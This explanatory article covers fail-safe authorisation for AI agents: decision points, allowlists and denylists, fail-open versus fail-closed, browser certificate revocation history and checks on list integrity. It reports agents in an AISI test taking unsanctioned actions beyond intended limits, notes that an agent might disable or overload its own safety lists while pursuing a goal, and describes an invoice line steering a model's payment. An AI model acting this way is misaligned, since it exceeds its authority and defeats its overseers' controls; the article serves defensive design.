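# Fail-safe authorisation and access control for autonomous AI agents

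## What do authorisation and fail-safe design mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little human direction at each step. A tool is a function that other software makes available to the model, such as searching a mailbox or sending money. Authorisation means deciding whether an identified party may take a given action. It differs from authentication, which establishes who the party is. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes the same distinction and calls the party a "principal", the entity that receives authorisations and that an organisation can therefore hold to account.

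When a fail-safe system fails, it ends up in the least harmful state available. In access control, that often, though not always, means refusing the request. Fail-safe design is urgent for agents because software checks their actions against lists of which agents may run, what they may do and which permissions have been withdrawn, and any of those lists can be missing, damaged or out of date.

### One invoice, from the clerk to the bank

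Suppose an accounts clerk is authorised to pay known suppliers up to £5,000, and she asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a stationery supplier. Her request passes part of her authority to the agent. Passing authority from a person to an agent, or from one agent to another, is called delegation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes four related terms. Authority is the whole scope of resources that a principal may use and effects that it may produce. A permission is one specific operation or access within that scope. The clerk's request is a grant, which hands over part of her authority under stated conditions and within company policy. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that lets a sensitive operation go ahead or widens the grant. If the invoice came to £6,000, the agent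 would need an approval from the clerk's manager.

The agent opens the invoice and finds a payee, an account number and an amount of £4,800. The model then produces a proposed tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the payment tool and includes those three values. No money moves unless software outside the model carries out the call.

That software has two parts. The policy decision point checks whether the rules allow the request, and the enforcement point then lets the call through or blocks it. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), an industry standard, defines the messages that pass between them, so that a company can get the two parts from different suppliers. The enforcement point sends the decision point a query with up to four elements. For the invoice, the subject is the agent, the action is making a payment (with the payee and amount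 as properties of the action), and the resource is the company's bank account. The fourth element, context, is optional and might hold the time of day. The decision point replies with true or false, sometimes with reasons. The payment may go ahead if the reply is true, but the enforcement point must block it if the reply is false.

Gazitt and colleagues note that many decision points store no facts of their own and expect the enforcement point to supply every attribute that the rules mention. The decision therefore depends on those attributes being correct. If the enforcement point copies the supplier's name from the model's text and nobody checks that the account number belongs to that supplier, a correct rule can approve a payment to the wrong account. The standard covers users and machines in general. The OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group*, which produced it, followed it in June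 2026 with drafts for agents.

Some designs put the decision earlier. In the system that *AgentCap* (2026) describes, the agent first submits its proposed call, with a declared intent, to a policy engine (the software that evaluates the rules). The engine checks three sets of facts:

- about the agent: whether it is in good standing and its trust score is high enough;
- about the request: whether the tool is in the catalogue, whether the rules permit the intent, and where the arguments came from;
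- about the session: whether the agent already holds the permissions on which this one depends, and whether the combination is a forbidden one.

If the request is authorised, the agent receives a token and presents it with the call. A gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. The token covers one action on one resource, for one agent in one session, with a fixed lifetime and a fixed number of uses. With a single-use token, the agent could not pay the stationery invoice twice. The idea is old; Saltzer and Schroeder described unforgeable tickets that a computer system accepts as proof of authorisation.

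Finally, the bank authenticates the company's credential and applies its own limits to the account. These checks are separate from the company's, as they should be, because a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, as Zhou and Zhang point out. Permission to read the invoice does not give an agent the right to send it to an outside service, let alone pay it. During this process, the company's software also records what it decided and why. A tamper-evident log is a record of this kind that lets an auditor detect later alteration or deletion.

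### The lists behind the decision

The policy decision point answers the question about the invoice by checking one or more safety lists, which are any lists checked before an agent may act. The agent registry is the authoritative list of agents that may run, with the owner, configuration and permissions of each. The invoice agent must be in the registry before any of its requests can be considered. An allowlist, such as the company's list of approved suppliers, names what is permitted, and everything else is refused. A denylist names only what is forbidden, such as payments to bank accounts involved in past frauds, and leaves the rest permitted. A revocation list contains credentials or permissions withdrawn before they were due to expire, such as the agent's payment credential if it is withdrawn on the day the clerk changes jobs.

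These lists differ in how they treat a missing entry. A supplier missing from the allowlist can't be paid, but an account missing from the denylist can, and a credential missing from the revocation list still works. An empty allowlist therefore blocks everything while an empty denylist blocks nothing, which is one reason for software to refuse requests when it cannot read a list.

All of them assume that the agent has its own identity, but in practice it often doesn't. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report in *Back to the Future* (August 2026) that people commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents. To the bank, the agent then appears to be the clerk, and nobody can withdraw its access without withdrawing hers. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have a unique identifier and its own credentials, tied to the person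 or system that operates it, and note that many vendors are building registries to support this.

Gazitt and colleagues define the true and false replies for an evaluation that succeeds, so neither reply covers a decision point that cannot load the supplier list and has therefore evaluated nothing. When a check cannot reach a conclusion, a system that fails closed refuses the action, and a system that fails open allows it.

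### Why "fail-safe" and "fail closed" are different things

A lock that is fail-safe for people can leave property insecure. Under *Approved Document B Volume 2* (2019), the UK Government's guidance on fire safety in buildings other than dwellings, electrically powered locks on escape routes should return to the unlocked position when the fire alarm operates, when the power or the system fails, and when somebody presses the override. Because the lock fails open, people inside can get out, but a thief could also get in during a power cut. Whoever specifies the lock has to decide which loss is worse, and the guidance puts people's safety ahead of the security of goods.

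For the invoice, by contrast, failing closed is usually less harmful. If the payment software fails closed, the supplier waits a day and may charge a late fee, whereas if it fails open, £4,800 may go to a stranger's account and never be recovered. Failing closed is then also the fail-safe choice, but only because of the kind of action involved and the consequences of delaying it.

The term "fail-safe" has blurred the distinction between access control and safety. Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" for the rule that no one has access by default. Smith (2012) observed that the phrase also applies to safety and control systems, and that writers who care mainly about access tend to restate it as "deny by default". His example is a shop's back door with a panic lock, which keeps outsiders out but lets anyone inside leave in an emergency, so it protects both stock and people. Similarly,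 an agent system can block payments while its lists are unreadable but still let the agent cancel a pending payment or alert a person.

### Eight principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder offered design principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, but experience suggested habits that made flaws rarer and less serious. The principles were still taught in 2017, when Levchenko (2017) showed students the original pages in *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security. The right-hand column below applies each principle to the invoice agent.

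| Principle | What it requires | What it asks of an agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small and simple | Put the decision to allow or refuse in a short component outside the model, which a reviewer can read line by line |
| Fail-safe defaults | Base access on permission rather than exclusion | Refuse a payment unless some rule permits it |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | Check every tool call, including retries and calls from other agents, and distrust remembered answers |
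| Open design | Do not depend on keeping the design secret | Assume that anyone who writes text for the agent to read also knows the rules |
| Separation of privilege | Where feasible, require two keys | Make large payments wait for a second person |
| Least privilege | Grant only what the job needs | Let the agent pay listed suppliers, and give it no other power over the account |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise the machinery that all users share | Keep credentials and stored data separate for each agent |
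| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy and routine | Ask the clerk few and clear questions, so that she reads them before she clicks |

In the text that Levchenko reproduces, the two men wrote that these principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. A violation is a symptom of possible trouble and calls for a careful review. They also mentioned two further ideas, which they thought fitted computers imperfectly. One was to compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's resources. The other was to record break-ins reliably instead of preventing them all, though they worried that a clever intruder could undo the record as well. According to Smith, logging had nonetheless become an essential feature of every secure system by 2012.

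Smith also judged that five of the eight principles still thrived and that practitioners had largely abandoned economy of mechanism, complete mediation and psychological acceptability. He called complete mediation sensible but obsolete, because a modern network spreads its decisions over firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to decide alone. Agent designs such as *AgentCap* are in effect attempts to restore it at the gateway between the model and its tools. That is a reasonable place to try, since tool calls are discrete and software can inspect each one. But a single call can set off further effects in services behind the gateway, as Zhou and Zhang warn, and a check on the first call does not cover those effects.

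### What agents change

A conventional payment program follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. It might collect the approved invoices at six o'clock and pay them in order, and a reviewer could read the code and list everything the program will do. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes. To find a missing account number, it may look in the ledger, search old email, or upload the invoice to an outside text-recognition service. All three routes lead to a paid invoice, but the third also discloses a document to another company. Zhou and Zhang argue that permission for one route need not cover another, and a completed task does not prove that the agent stayed within its authority. People who write the rules must therefore leave room for useful exploration without knowing in advance which actions it will involve.

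Agents also act fast and in parallel. NIST expects them to operate at far greater speed and scale than people, so a mistake that would lead a clerk to make one wrong payment could lead an agent to make hundreds before anyone checks. Parallel work also introduces its own errors. If the bank's acknowledgement gets lost, a retry may pay the same invoice again. A payment waiting in a queue may go out after the clerk has withdrawn her approval.

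An agent can also delegate to other agents. The invoice agent might start a second one to compare the invoice with the purchase order. Saltzer and Schroeder called one principal authorising another "propagation", so the problem is older than AI, but a program can now do it many times during one task without asking anybody. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026), an opinion piece by a designer of authorisation systems, proposes that authority should narrow at every step down such a chain. The second agent, for example, needs to read the two documents but does not need the payment tool.

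The invoice is a further difficulty because someone outside the company wrote it. A conventional program only copies the invoice's fields into a database. A language model reads the invoice and its instructions together as text, so a line stating that the supplier's bank details have changed may alter what the model proposes. Zhou and Zhang point out that information can influence a decision without granting any authority. The invoice may supply the amount, and a trusted directory may supply evidence of the right account, but neither can approve a payment. The decision point should check the account number against the company's supplier list, regardless of what is written on the invoice.

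Finally, agents often have more capability than authority, meaning that their tools and credentials technically let them do more than they are permitted to do. Offices tolerate the same excess in employees. A clerk with access to the whole account does not empty it, partly because of controls and partly because of her own judgement and the prospect of losing her job. Excess access is harder to justify for an agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, argues that the office arrangement does not carry over to software. Engineers can turn some of the controls into code, such as a second approval for large sums, but an agent has no job to lose, and no organisation can assume that it will recognise an exceptional case and hold back.

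The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber security test in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Bhushan interprets this as a case of agents being able to do more than they were meant to be authorised to do. The published facts support this interpretation, because the agents did not break out of their test environment and used internet access that the testers had deliberately given them. The count does not show how often agents in ordinary use would act this way. The testers had switched off some of the models' safety filters, and AISI cautions that it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. AISI found no resulting harm. It also acknowledged that nobody had specifically told the agents not to exploit their open internet access, so at least part of the limit they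 overstepped was something the testers expected but had not written down as a rule that software could check.

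## Why should an unreadable safety list lead to refusal?

A written rule cannot stop an agent if the software fails to load the list that contains it. Suppose a disk fault makes the invoice agent's lists unreadable, and the software treats each list as empty. The list of approved suppliers then fails closed, while the list of accounts involved in past frauds fails open. *Access Control and Authorization*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, describes this as the usual pattern for allowlists and denylists.

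Whether losing a list blocks actions or allows them depends on how the software treats anything missing from it, not on what the list is called. A list of suppliers whose invoices need a manager's approval works as a denylist, because the software pays any supplier missing from it without that approval. If the software reads the list as empty, no supplier's invoice needs approval. Losing an agent registry stops every agent if the software refuses agents it cannot find there, but removes the limits on every agent if the software treats unregistered agents as ordinary programs running under the clerk's name.

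### Empty and unreadable are different states

TCP Wrappers, a program that decides which computers may connect to a Unix server, treats a missing list as an empty one. According to its manual page, Tribblix's *HOSTS_ACCESS(5)*, the program first checks an allow file and accepts the connection if it finds a match. Otherwise it checks a deny file, rejects the connection if it finds a match there, and accepts everything else. Suppose an administrator names three trusted computers in the allow file and all computers in the deny file. If the allow file disappears, nobody can connect, and the owners of the trusted computers will soon complain. Losing the deny file lets everybody connect, which gives nobody a reason to complain. Debian's *hosts_access.5*, a copy of the same manual, notes that an administrator can turn access control off by providing no files.

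OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote servers, can check keys against a list of withdrawn ones. Red Hat's *Revoking an SSH CA Certificate* warns that a server that cannot read this file will refuse key-based login to all users, including those whose keys have not been withdrawn. An empty file is a valid list with no withdrawn keys, so everyone can log in.

A third program, the Linux module pam_listfile, leaves the choice to the administrator. According to its manual page, *pam_listfile(8)*, one setting determines whether the list allows or denies access, and another determines what happens when the module cannot open the file. Administrators are advised to specify both rather than rely on a default. The example in CentOS's *pam_listfile* bans named users from a file-transfer service and sets the error option to "succeed". A banned user therefore passes this check whenever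 the file is missing, though they still need a password. Another option stops the module from logging missing list files as errors. If an administrator combines it with "succeed", the ban can lapse with nothing in the log.

A lookup has three possible results: the entry is on the list, it is not on the list, or the lookup failed. A program that stores the result as true or false has to record a failed lookup as one of the other two. Even an allowlist needs the third result. If the software treats a damaged supplier file as an empty list, it refuses the payments, but it also logs thousands of suppliers as "unapproved", and whoever investigates will start in the wrong place.

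A partial read also counts as a failure. If a denylist stops loading halfway, the software permits everything in the missing half, even though the list is not empty and may look sound. Signatures and expiry dates can help software recognise such a list, but it still needs a rule for handling requests that arrive before someone repairs the fault.

### The arguments for refusing

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the oldest argument for refusal. In the pages that Levchenko reproduces, they wrote that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to fail by refusing, which people detect quickly, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Users constantly try to do what they are allowed to do, so a wrong refusal soon gets in someone's way. Few of them try what is forbidden, so a gap in the exclusions can stay open for years.

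The two men had design and programming mistakes in mind, but their reasoning applies fairly well to a list that fails to load, which is a fault in operation. Rundeck's *Revoke SSH Keys*, a set of instructions for administrators, warns that if they restart OpenSSH without the file of withdrawn keys, key-based logins will fail and the server's log will show an error. Someone would soon notice. The TCP Wrappers server with no deny file keeps working normally for every legitimate user, so the fault could go unnoticed.

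This argument is somewhat weaker for agents. A clerk whose payment fails will call someone, but an agent working at night may record the refusal and move on to the next invoice, or look for another route to the same goal. A wrong refusal is "quickly detected" only if the software reports it to a person. The argument also assumes that "denied access" is a safe state, which Massacci, of the University of Trento, states as an explicit hypothesis. If that hypothesis holds, a system that starts from denial and fails to grant a permission returns to a safe state. The conclusion does not follow where denial itself does harm, as with a locked fire exit.

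Another reason to refuse is that a refusal is usually easier to reverse than a permission. The company can still send a refused payment after it repairs the list, but repairing the list does not recover money already paid to a stranger. This difference matters less for actions the agent can undo, such as writing a draft, than for those it cannot, such as disclosing a confidential document to a competitor. A refusal can also be irreversible, for example if it makes the company miss a tender deadline.

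The most important security reason to refuse is that someone may cause the failure on purpose. If software fails open, a fraudster can get through by interrupting the lookup, without forging an approval or stealing a credential. On the TCP Wrappers server, anyone who can delete one file can in effect overrule the list.

The agent itself may have made the list unreadable. It often runs on the same machines and networks as the lists that limit it, it can send requests much faster than a person, and the list may block actions that would help it reach its goal. It could overload the lookup service with retries, or delete the list while clearing disk space, without intending to evade control. If its requests then succeed, the failure has helped it finish the task. Failing closed removes that advantage, because an agent that breaks the list also stops its own work. The drawback is that a saboteur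 can stop everyone's work by breaking the list.

### When is refusal the cheaper mistake?

These arguments favour refusal without establishing how much inconvenience it is worth. A short calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose a request arrives while the list is unreadable. Let q be the probability that the list, if the software could read it, would forbid the request. Let H be the harm of permitting a forbidden request and C the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Permitting everything during the failure has an expected loss of qH per request, and refusing everything has an expected loss of (1 − q)C. Refusal is cheaper when

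qH > (1 − q)C

Moving the terms in q to one side gives q(C + H) > C, so the software should refuse when

q > C / (C + H)

For an agent that pays building contractors, a payment to a fraudster might lose £100,000, and a wrongly delayed payment might cost £50 in fees and staff time. The threshold is then 50 / 100,050, or about 0.05% (roughly one request in 2,000). If q is 0.01%, permitting costs £10 per request on average and refusing costs almost £50, so permitting is cheaper. If q is 1%, permitting costs £1,000 on average and refusing costs £49.50, about a twentieth as much.

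A change in who causes the failures can raise q from 0.01% to 1%, even if the number of fraudulent requests stays the same. The table below assumes a million requests, 100 of them fraudulent, and ordinary faults that interrupt 1% of lookups.

| | Failures unrelated to fraud | Fraudsters always cause a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests made during a failure | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Fraudulent requests made during a failure | 1 | 100 |
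| q | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| Total loss if the software permits | £100,000 | £10,000,000 |
| Total loss if the software refuses | £499,950 | £499,950 |

More generally, let p be the share of all requests that the list forbids and f the share of legitimate lookups that fail by accident. If attackers always provoke a failure, then

q = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

As f falls, q rises. Cutting accidental failures in the example from 1% to 0.1% raises q to about 9%, because attacks make up a larger share of the remaining failures. A reliable lookup service therefore strengthens the case for refusal, because fewer legitimate users are refused and each failure is more likely to be an attack. By contrast, if half of all legitimate lookups fail, q falls to 0.02% and permitting is cheaper, even though fraudsters provoke a failure every time. Permitting still loses £10 million in that case, and refusing loses about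 £25 million, so the useful remedy is to repair the service.

The stakes matter as much as the probability. For the stationery supplier's invoice of £4,800, with the same £50 cost of delay, the threshold is just over 1%. Even if fraudsters can provoke every failure they need, refusing and permitting the payment have nearly the same expected cost. If the agent only wants to read a public price list, H is close to zero and refusing achieves almost nothing. The case for refusal is therefore strong where a wrong permission does far more damage than a delay, and where failures may be linked to attacks. Where the stakes are low and failures are random, failing open can be the better choice.

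Nobody will know these quantities precisely, and q is especially hard to estimate because it depends on the policy itself. Once fraudsters learn that failures let payments through, they have a reason to cause failures, so a company that found no fraud among last year's failures can't conclude that failing open is safe. C is uncertain too. One delayed payment may cost £50, but stopping every payment for a day can do more harm than the sum of the separate delays. The software can reduce C by holding a request until the list is readable again, or by passing it to a person, instead of rejecting it.

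### How browsers came to ignore a failed check

Web browsers had to make this choice on a very large scale. When a browser opens a secure connection, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that binds the site's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority issues it. If a thief copies the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires, but browsers need to find out. For many years the authority either published a list of revoked certificates or answered queries about individual certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Both methods work as denylists, because a certificate stays good until the authority declares otherwise. If the authority did not answer, the major browsers accepted the certificate. Browser engineers call this "soft-fail" (failing open) and the strict alternative "hard-fail" (failing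 closed).

They had practical reasons. Adam Langley, an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome browser, wrote on his blog, ImperialViolet (2011), that if browsers insisted on an answer, a breakdown at one certificate authority could make huge sections of the web unreachable. Hotel and café networks caused trouble every day, because many of them show a secure login page and block all other traffic until the guest signs in, including the traffic the browser needs to check that page's certificate. A browser that insisted on an answer could never get past the login page.

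Mozilla had tried strict checking in tests of its Firefox browser. In a mailing-list debate, *Why is security.OCSP.require option set to false by default?* (Stradling, Nigg, Nightingale and others, 2009), a Mozilla developer reported that too many sites became unreachable. Users and site owners blamed Firefox because the same sites worked in Internet Explorer. Another participant recalled that some certificate authorities' servers could handle only one or two requests a second, and that Mozilla's own add-ons site had gone down when its authority could not keep up.

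The authorities disputed this. Rob Stradling of Comodo replied in the same debate that his company's servers handled many hundreds of requests a second and that VeriSign claimed more than a billion a day. He suggested that browsers should require an answer, to force the weaker authorities to improve. Mozilla's developers wanted to require one eventually but would not be the first to do so. One of them proposed showing a red warning bar in the meantime. Johnathan Nightingale of Mozilla doubted that this information would help users make better decisions, and another participant expected users to start clicking past the warnings out of habit.

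That July, *Defeating OCSP With The Character '3'* (Marlinspike, 2009) had shown how easily an attacker could exploit the policy. The authority's signature covered the part of a reply that gave the certificate's status, but not the error code. Someone who controlled the connection could therefore forge a "try again later" reply without having any key. Most of the software then accepted the certificate without warning the user, even though it had received no evidence that the certificate was good.

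He also told Mozilla, and bsterne filed the report in the company's bug tracker as *OCSP bypass with tryLater in responseStatus*. An engineer there divided the outcomes into three: an authentic "good", an authentic "bad", and anything else. By default, Firefox accepted the certificate in the last case, because historically the chance of getting any reply had not been high. The engineers first rated the problem critical and later downgraded it to low. One of them reasoned that an attacker who could forge the error could just as easily block the reply, so fixing the forgery would gain nothing. The same engineer identified the whole approach as the real fault, because there were too many reasons not to be strict by default, yet "it only works if we are strict by default". Mozilla closed the report as invalid after about six years.

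### Langley's criticism and the browser makers' reply

Langley wrote in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) that a revocation check that fails open is "like a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". It may work 99% of the time, but the remaining 1% includes attacks, the case in the right-hand column of the table above. An attacker who can intercept a person's connection to a bank can usually intercept the revocation check too, so the check tends to fail during an attack. Every user also had to wait for the checks. A successful one took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and it disclosed to the certificate authority which sites the user was visiting.

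ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) works through several kinds of attack and finds that the online revocation check stops none of them. Someone running a fake wireless network controls all of the victim's traffic and can block the check, as can a government that controls the cables into a country. An attacker who has instead redirected the site's address may be unable to block the check, but can obtain new certificates by posing as the site's owner, or can supply an unexpired reply that the certificate authority signed before the revocation.

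Langley also gave an exception that supports his reasoning, in which a computer checks the signature on a program that arrived by email. An attacker can email a malicious program without having any control over the victim's network, and so cannot easily make the revocation check fail. Langley argued that a check that fails open is still worthwhile in this case, because it forces the attacker to intercept traffic as well as send an email. This case uses the same policy and type of list as the browser, and differs only in the attacker's ability to make the check fail.

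Mozilla's engineers agreed that failing open gave little protection, but argued that failing closed would disrupt too much legitimate browsing. The decision rule supports them more than the seat-belt comparison suggests. If an authority's server never answers, every legitimate visitor meets a failure, so the failure is no evidence of an attack. One small authority, ipsCA, was in that position during the 2009 debate, and Nightingale estimated that withdrawing trust from it would break the sites of about 6,000 certificate holders. Browser makers also had a reason to weigh C more heavily than their users would have, because a browser that refused would lose users to one that did not, while the harm from accepting a stolen certificate fell on whoever typed a password into the fake site.

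MozillaWiki's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, a policy page describing plans as of early 2019, shows that the compromise was still in place. Mozilla wanted Firefox to fail closed "to the greatest extent possible", but by default the browser still ignored the check if it received no valid reply within two seconds, or ten seconds for a higher grade of certificate. It did show an error when the authority's server returned an explicit "try again later". An attacker could therefore no longer bypass the check by forging that message, but could still do so by blocking the reply.

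### Moving the list into the browser

To avoid depending on a live answer, Google began in 2012 to compile a list of important revocations, the CRLSet, and send it to every copy of Chrome through the browser's update system. An attacker can still block updates, but Langley explained on ImperialViolet that the attacker must block them constantly from the moment of revocation, whereas an online check only has to be blocked during the attack. ImperialViolet (2014) also reports that critics of Chrome defended the older method by claiming that a user who had downloaded a revocation list on a safe network would be protected later on a hostile one. This is true only if the user happened to fetch the right list in time. Pushing the list to every browser in advance makes it much more likely that the user has it in time.

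CRLSets were small because Google hoped to include only revocations that mattered for security and omit routine ones, such as those for certificates replaced for administrative reasons. Langley admitted in 2014 that certificate authorities had mostly not supplied the information needed to tell the two apart. A partial denylist permits whatever it omits, and Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) reports that recent CRLSets cover about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1%. About half of all revocations have no stated reason, and Mozilla suspects that some certificate owners leave the reason out to avoid disclosing a security problem.

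CRLite, Mozilla's system, includes every revocation Mozilla can find. Mozilla collects the revoked certificates that appear in Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of issued certificates, and compresses them into a file that Firefox stores and searches locally. The certificate authorities' original lists total 300 megabytes, but Firefox users download an average of 300 kilobytes a day, half the size of a CRLSet. The browser updates its copy every 12 hours. An earlier design that Mozilla tested in 2020 used too much bandwidth for general release.

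The change also made browsing faster. Mozilla found that the median online check delayed a connection by 100 milliseconds. As the share of checks that used CRLite rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. The trade-off between safety and speed had come from how browsers got revocation data, and CRLite removed much of it.

The software also had to distinguish certificates that were not revoked from those whose status was unknown. A certificate's absence from the list proves nothing if the certificate is too new for the latest file or never appeared in the public logs. The 2019 plan on MozillaWiki was to fall back on other kinds of check in those cases. Schanck (2022), in *Enforce CRLite revoked status when OCSP confirmation fails*, dealt with the opposite case, in which the local list marks a certificate as revoked and Firefox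 asks the authority to confirm it. After the change, Firefox still treats the certificate as revoked if the authority's server is unreachable or returns an error, so an attacker can no longer get it accepted by interrupting the second check.

Mozilla tested the current version of CRLite in Firefox 135 and 136 and planned the full desktop release for Firefox 137 on 1 April 2025, according to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* (2025). In August 2025 it announced that Firefox 142 would stop using OCSP for basic certificates, which confirm only that the holder controls the site's address. Schanck's *Enable CRLite on mobile* brought the system to Android in version 145. Certificate authorities are also withdrawing their OCSP services now that industry rules no longer require them. Google Trust Services postponed its withdrawal to 1 May 2026 after customers asked for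 more time, according to its *OCSP Support Update* (2025).

The transition has had gaps. In Mozilla's *Bug 1429800 (crlite)*, a user reported that Firefox was accepting revoked certificates from Let's Encrypt, a large authority that had stopped offering OCSP for new certificates. This is only one report, but it shows the danger of removing a check before its replacement covers the same cases. Mozilla (2026) told an industry forum in March that it wanted authorities to separate security revocations from administrative ones, partly to keep the CRLite data fresher and more compact. Google had hoped for the same separation in 2012.

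The history of web browsers gives good evidence against failing open where an attacker can cause the failure. It gives much less evidence that failing closed would have worked, because the major browsers never made strict online checking their default. Mozilla has shown that a browser can avoid most of the failures by storing a nearly complete list locally. With fewer accidental failures, refusing in the remaining cases becomes less disruptive and, as the formula for q implies, better justified.

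An alternative is to require recent proof that a certificate is still valid, which makes the denylist work more like an allowlist. Some certificates require the site to present a recent signed confirmation of validity, and Firefox shows an error if it is missing. Very short-lived certificates have a similar effect because the holder must keep obtaining new ones, and Firefox does not check revocation for those valid for less than ten days.

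OpenAI's Codex, an agent that writes and runs code, moved quickly from failing open to failing closed. Companies that use it can impose requirements, which OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes as controls that administrators enforce and users cannot override. Codex fetches them from OpenAI's servers. A change note of 30 January 2026 in *Agent IDE*, a public copy of Codex's source code, shows that the first version failed open and lists failing closed as future work. Less than two weeks later, according to the *cloud-requirements* directory in the same source code, the developers added a signed local cache of the requirements that expires after an hour. If Codex cannot verify or interpret the cache, it ignores it and fetches the requirements again. A later version fails closed for business and enterprise accounts when it cannot load the requirements. The developers intended the signature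 to stop only unsophisticated tampering, since a determined user could compile Codex without these checks.

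## How can a program tell a sound list from a missing, forged or outdated one?

Codex checks the signature, expiry date and format of its cached requirements. It also checks that they belong to the current user, according to *cloud-requirements*. A safety list needs those four checks, plus one that catches a missing or incomplete file and one that catches a genuine list that a newer one has replaced.

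| Check | Fault or attack it catches | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The file is present and complete | A lost file, an interrupted download, an endless stream of data | Fetch it again |
| It parses strictly | A typing error, or a format newer than the software | Reject the whole file and report the line |
| Enough authorised keys signed it | A forgery, later tampering, a single stolen key | Discard it and raise an alarm |
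| Its version is no lower than the last one seen | Replay of an old list, a server restored from an old backup | Discard it and keep the newer list |
| It has not expired | Someone withholding newer lists, or a publisher that has stopped working | Stop relying on it |
| It is meant for this system | A valid list from a test system or another company | Discard it and report the mix-up |

If a new file fails a check, the program can keep using a list it already holds, provided that list still passes. If no list passes, the program has to refuse requests.

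The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, covers most of these checks. Safety lists present the same problem as updates, because a machine has to act on a file that arrives over a network an attacker may control. Work on TUF began in late 2009, building on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software.

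### Missing, empty and incomplete files

A program cannot determine from a denylist alone whether the whole file has arrived. TUF solves this with a separate signed file that contains the length and hash of the file to be downloaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The program stops downloading at the listed length and checks that the file's hash matches the listed one. If it does not have the length in advance, it sets its own limit, perhaps tens of kilobytes, so that an attacker cannot overwhelm it with an endless reply.

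An empty list should be equally explicit. TUF lets a publisher sign a list with no entries to show that no files are available, which a client cannot confuse with a list that never arrived. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes the same distinction in Codex, where administrators can list the MCP servers (programs that offer tools to an agent) that Codex may use. An empty list disables every server, whereas leaving the list out imposes no such limit. A tool that removed empty lists before saving the file would therefore lift the ban.

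Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a command that shows an administrator whether their company's settings loaded, the company has none, the fetch failed, or the program skipped the fetch (Anthropic, *Configure server-managed settings*).

### Why the parser should be strict

Suppose a company keeps a denylist of 500 fraudulent bank accounts, one per line, and somebody leaves a stray quotation mark in line 12. A lenient parser (the part of a program that turns text into data) might stop there and return only the first 11 accounts. The agent can then pay the other 489, and nothing looks wrong because the list still contains real accounts. If the parser skips only the bad line, the agent can pay just one fraudulent account, but it may be the one added that morning. A signature does not help if the mistake was already in the file when it was signed. A strict parser rejects the whole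 file and reports the error in line 12.

Internet engineers long followed the opposite advice, the robustness principle: "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) traces it to an early specification of the Internet Protocol, which acknowledged that people might interpret the text differently. Tolerance helped imperfect programs work together while the network was young. A later version told programmers to discard faulty input silently when in doubt, which for a denylist means dropping a prohibition without telling anyone.

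Thomson and Schinazi argue that silent tolerance also makes errors permanent. Once enough programs accept a mistake, new ones have to accept it too, whereas a fatal error gets noticed and gives someone a reason to fix the mistake. They were writing about protocols that many independent parties use. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the document, approved it broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers questioned how widely the advice applied. Strictness is easier to justify for a safety list, because the same organisation usually writes the list and runs the programs that read it.

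A program can sometimes tolerate invalid data safely. Internet routers use a protocol called BGP to tell each other which addresses they can reach. The original rule required a router to reset its connection with a neighbour after one invalid message. Many operators instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard adopted that practice. A route announcement resembles an allowlist entry, so dropping a bad one removes a route without adding any. Dropping a bad line from a list of approved suppliers is safe for the same reason, but dropping one from a denylist could let through a supplier that should be blocked.

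Claude Code is deliberately lenient. If part of a company's settings is invalid, it reports an error, applies the valid parts and replaces some of the invalid values with stricter ones. This makes sense because the program by default runs without the company's server settings if it has never received any. On a new machine, rejecting the whole file over one typing error would leave none of its restrictions in force. A strict parser is safer where the software refuses requests without a valid list.

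Errors do the least harm when they are caught before publication. *AgentHub* (2025), a prototype registry for AI agents, checks each entry against a strict schema (a description of the permitted fields), converts it to a standard form and stores it under its hash. An author can fix a typing error caught at this stage in a few minutes. If the receiving programs were the first to detect it, the same error could stop every agent in the company. Those programs still need strict parsers, in case someone bypasses the publishing tool.

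TUF requires clients to preserve fields they do not recognise, so that publishers can add information without breaking older software. But a new field in a safety list might be a restriction, such as a £1,000 limit on an agent's payments, and older software that ignores it would allow larger payments. TUF also requires clients to check a format number inside the signed file. A safety list can use such a number to make older software refuse a format it does not fully support.

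### Signatures from enough keys

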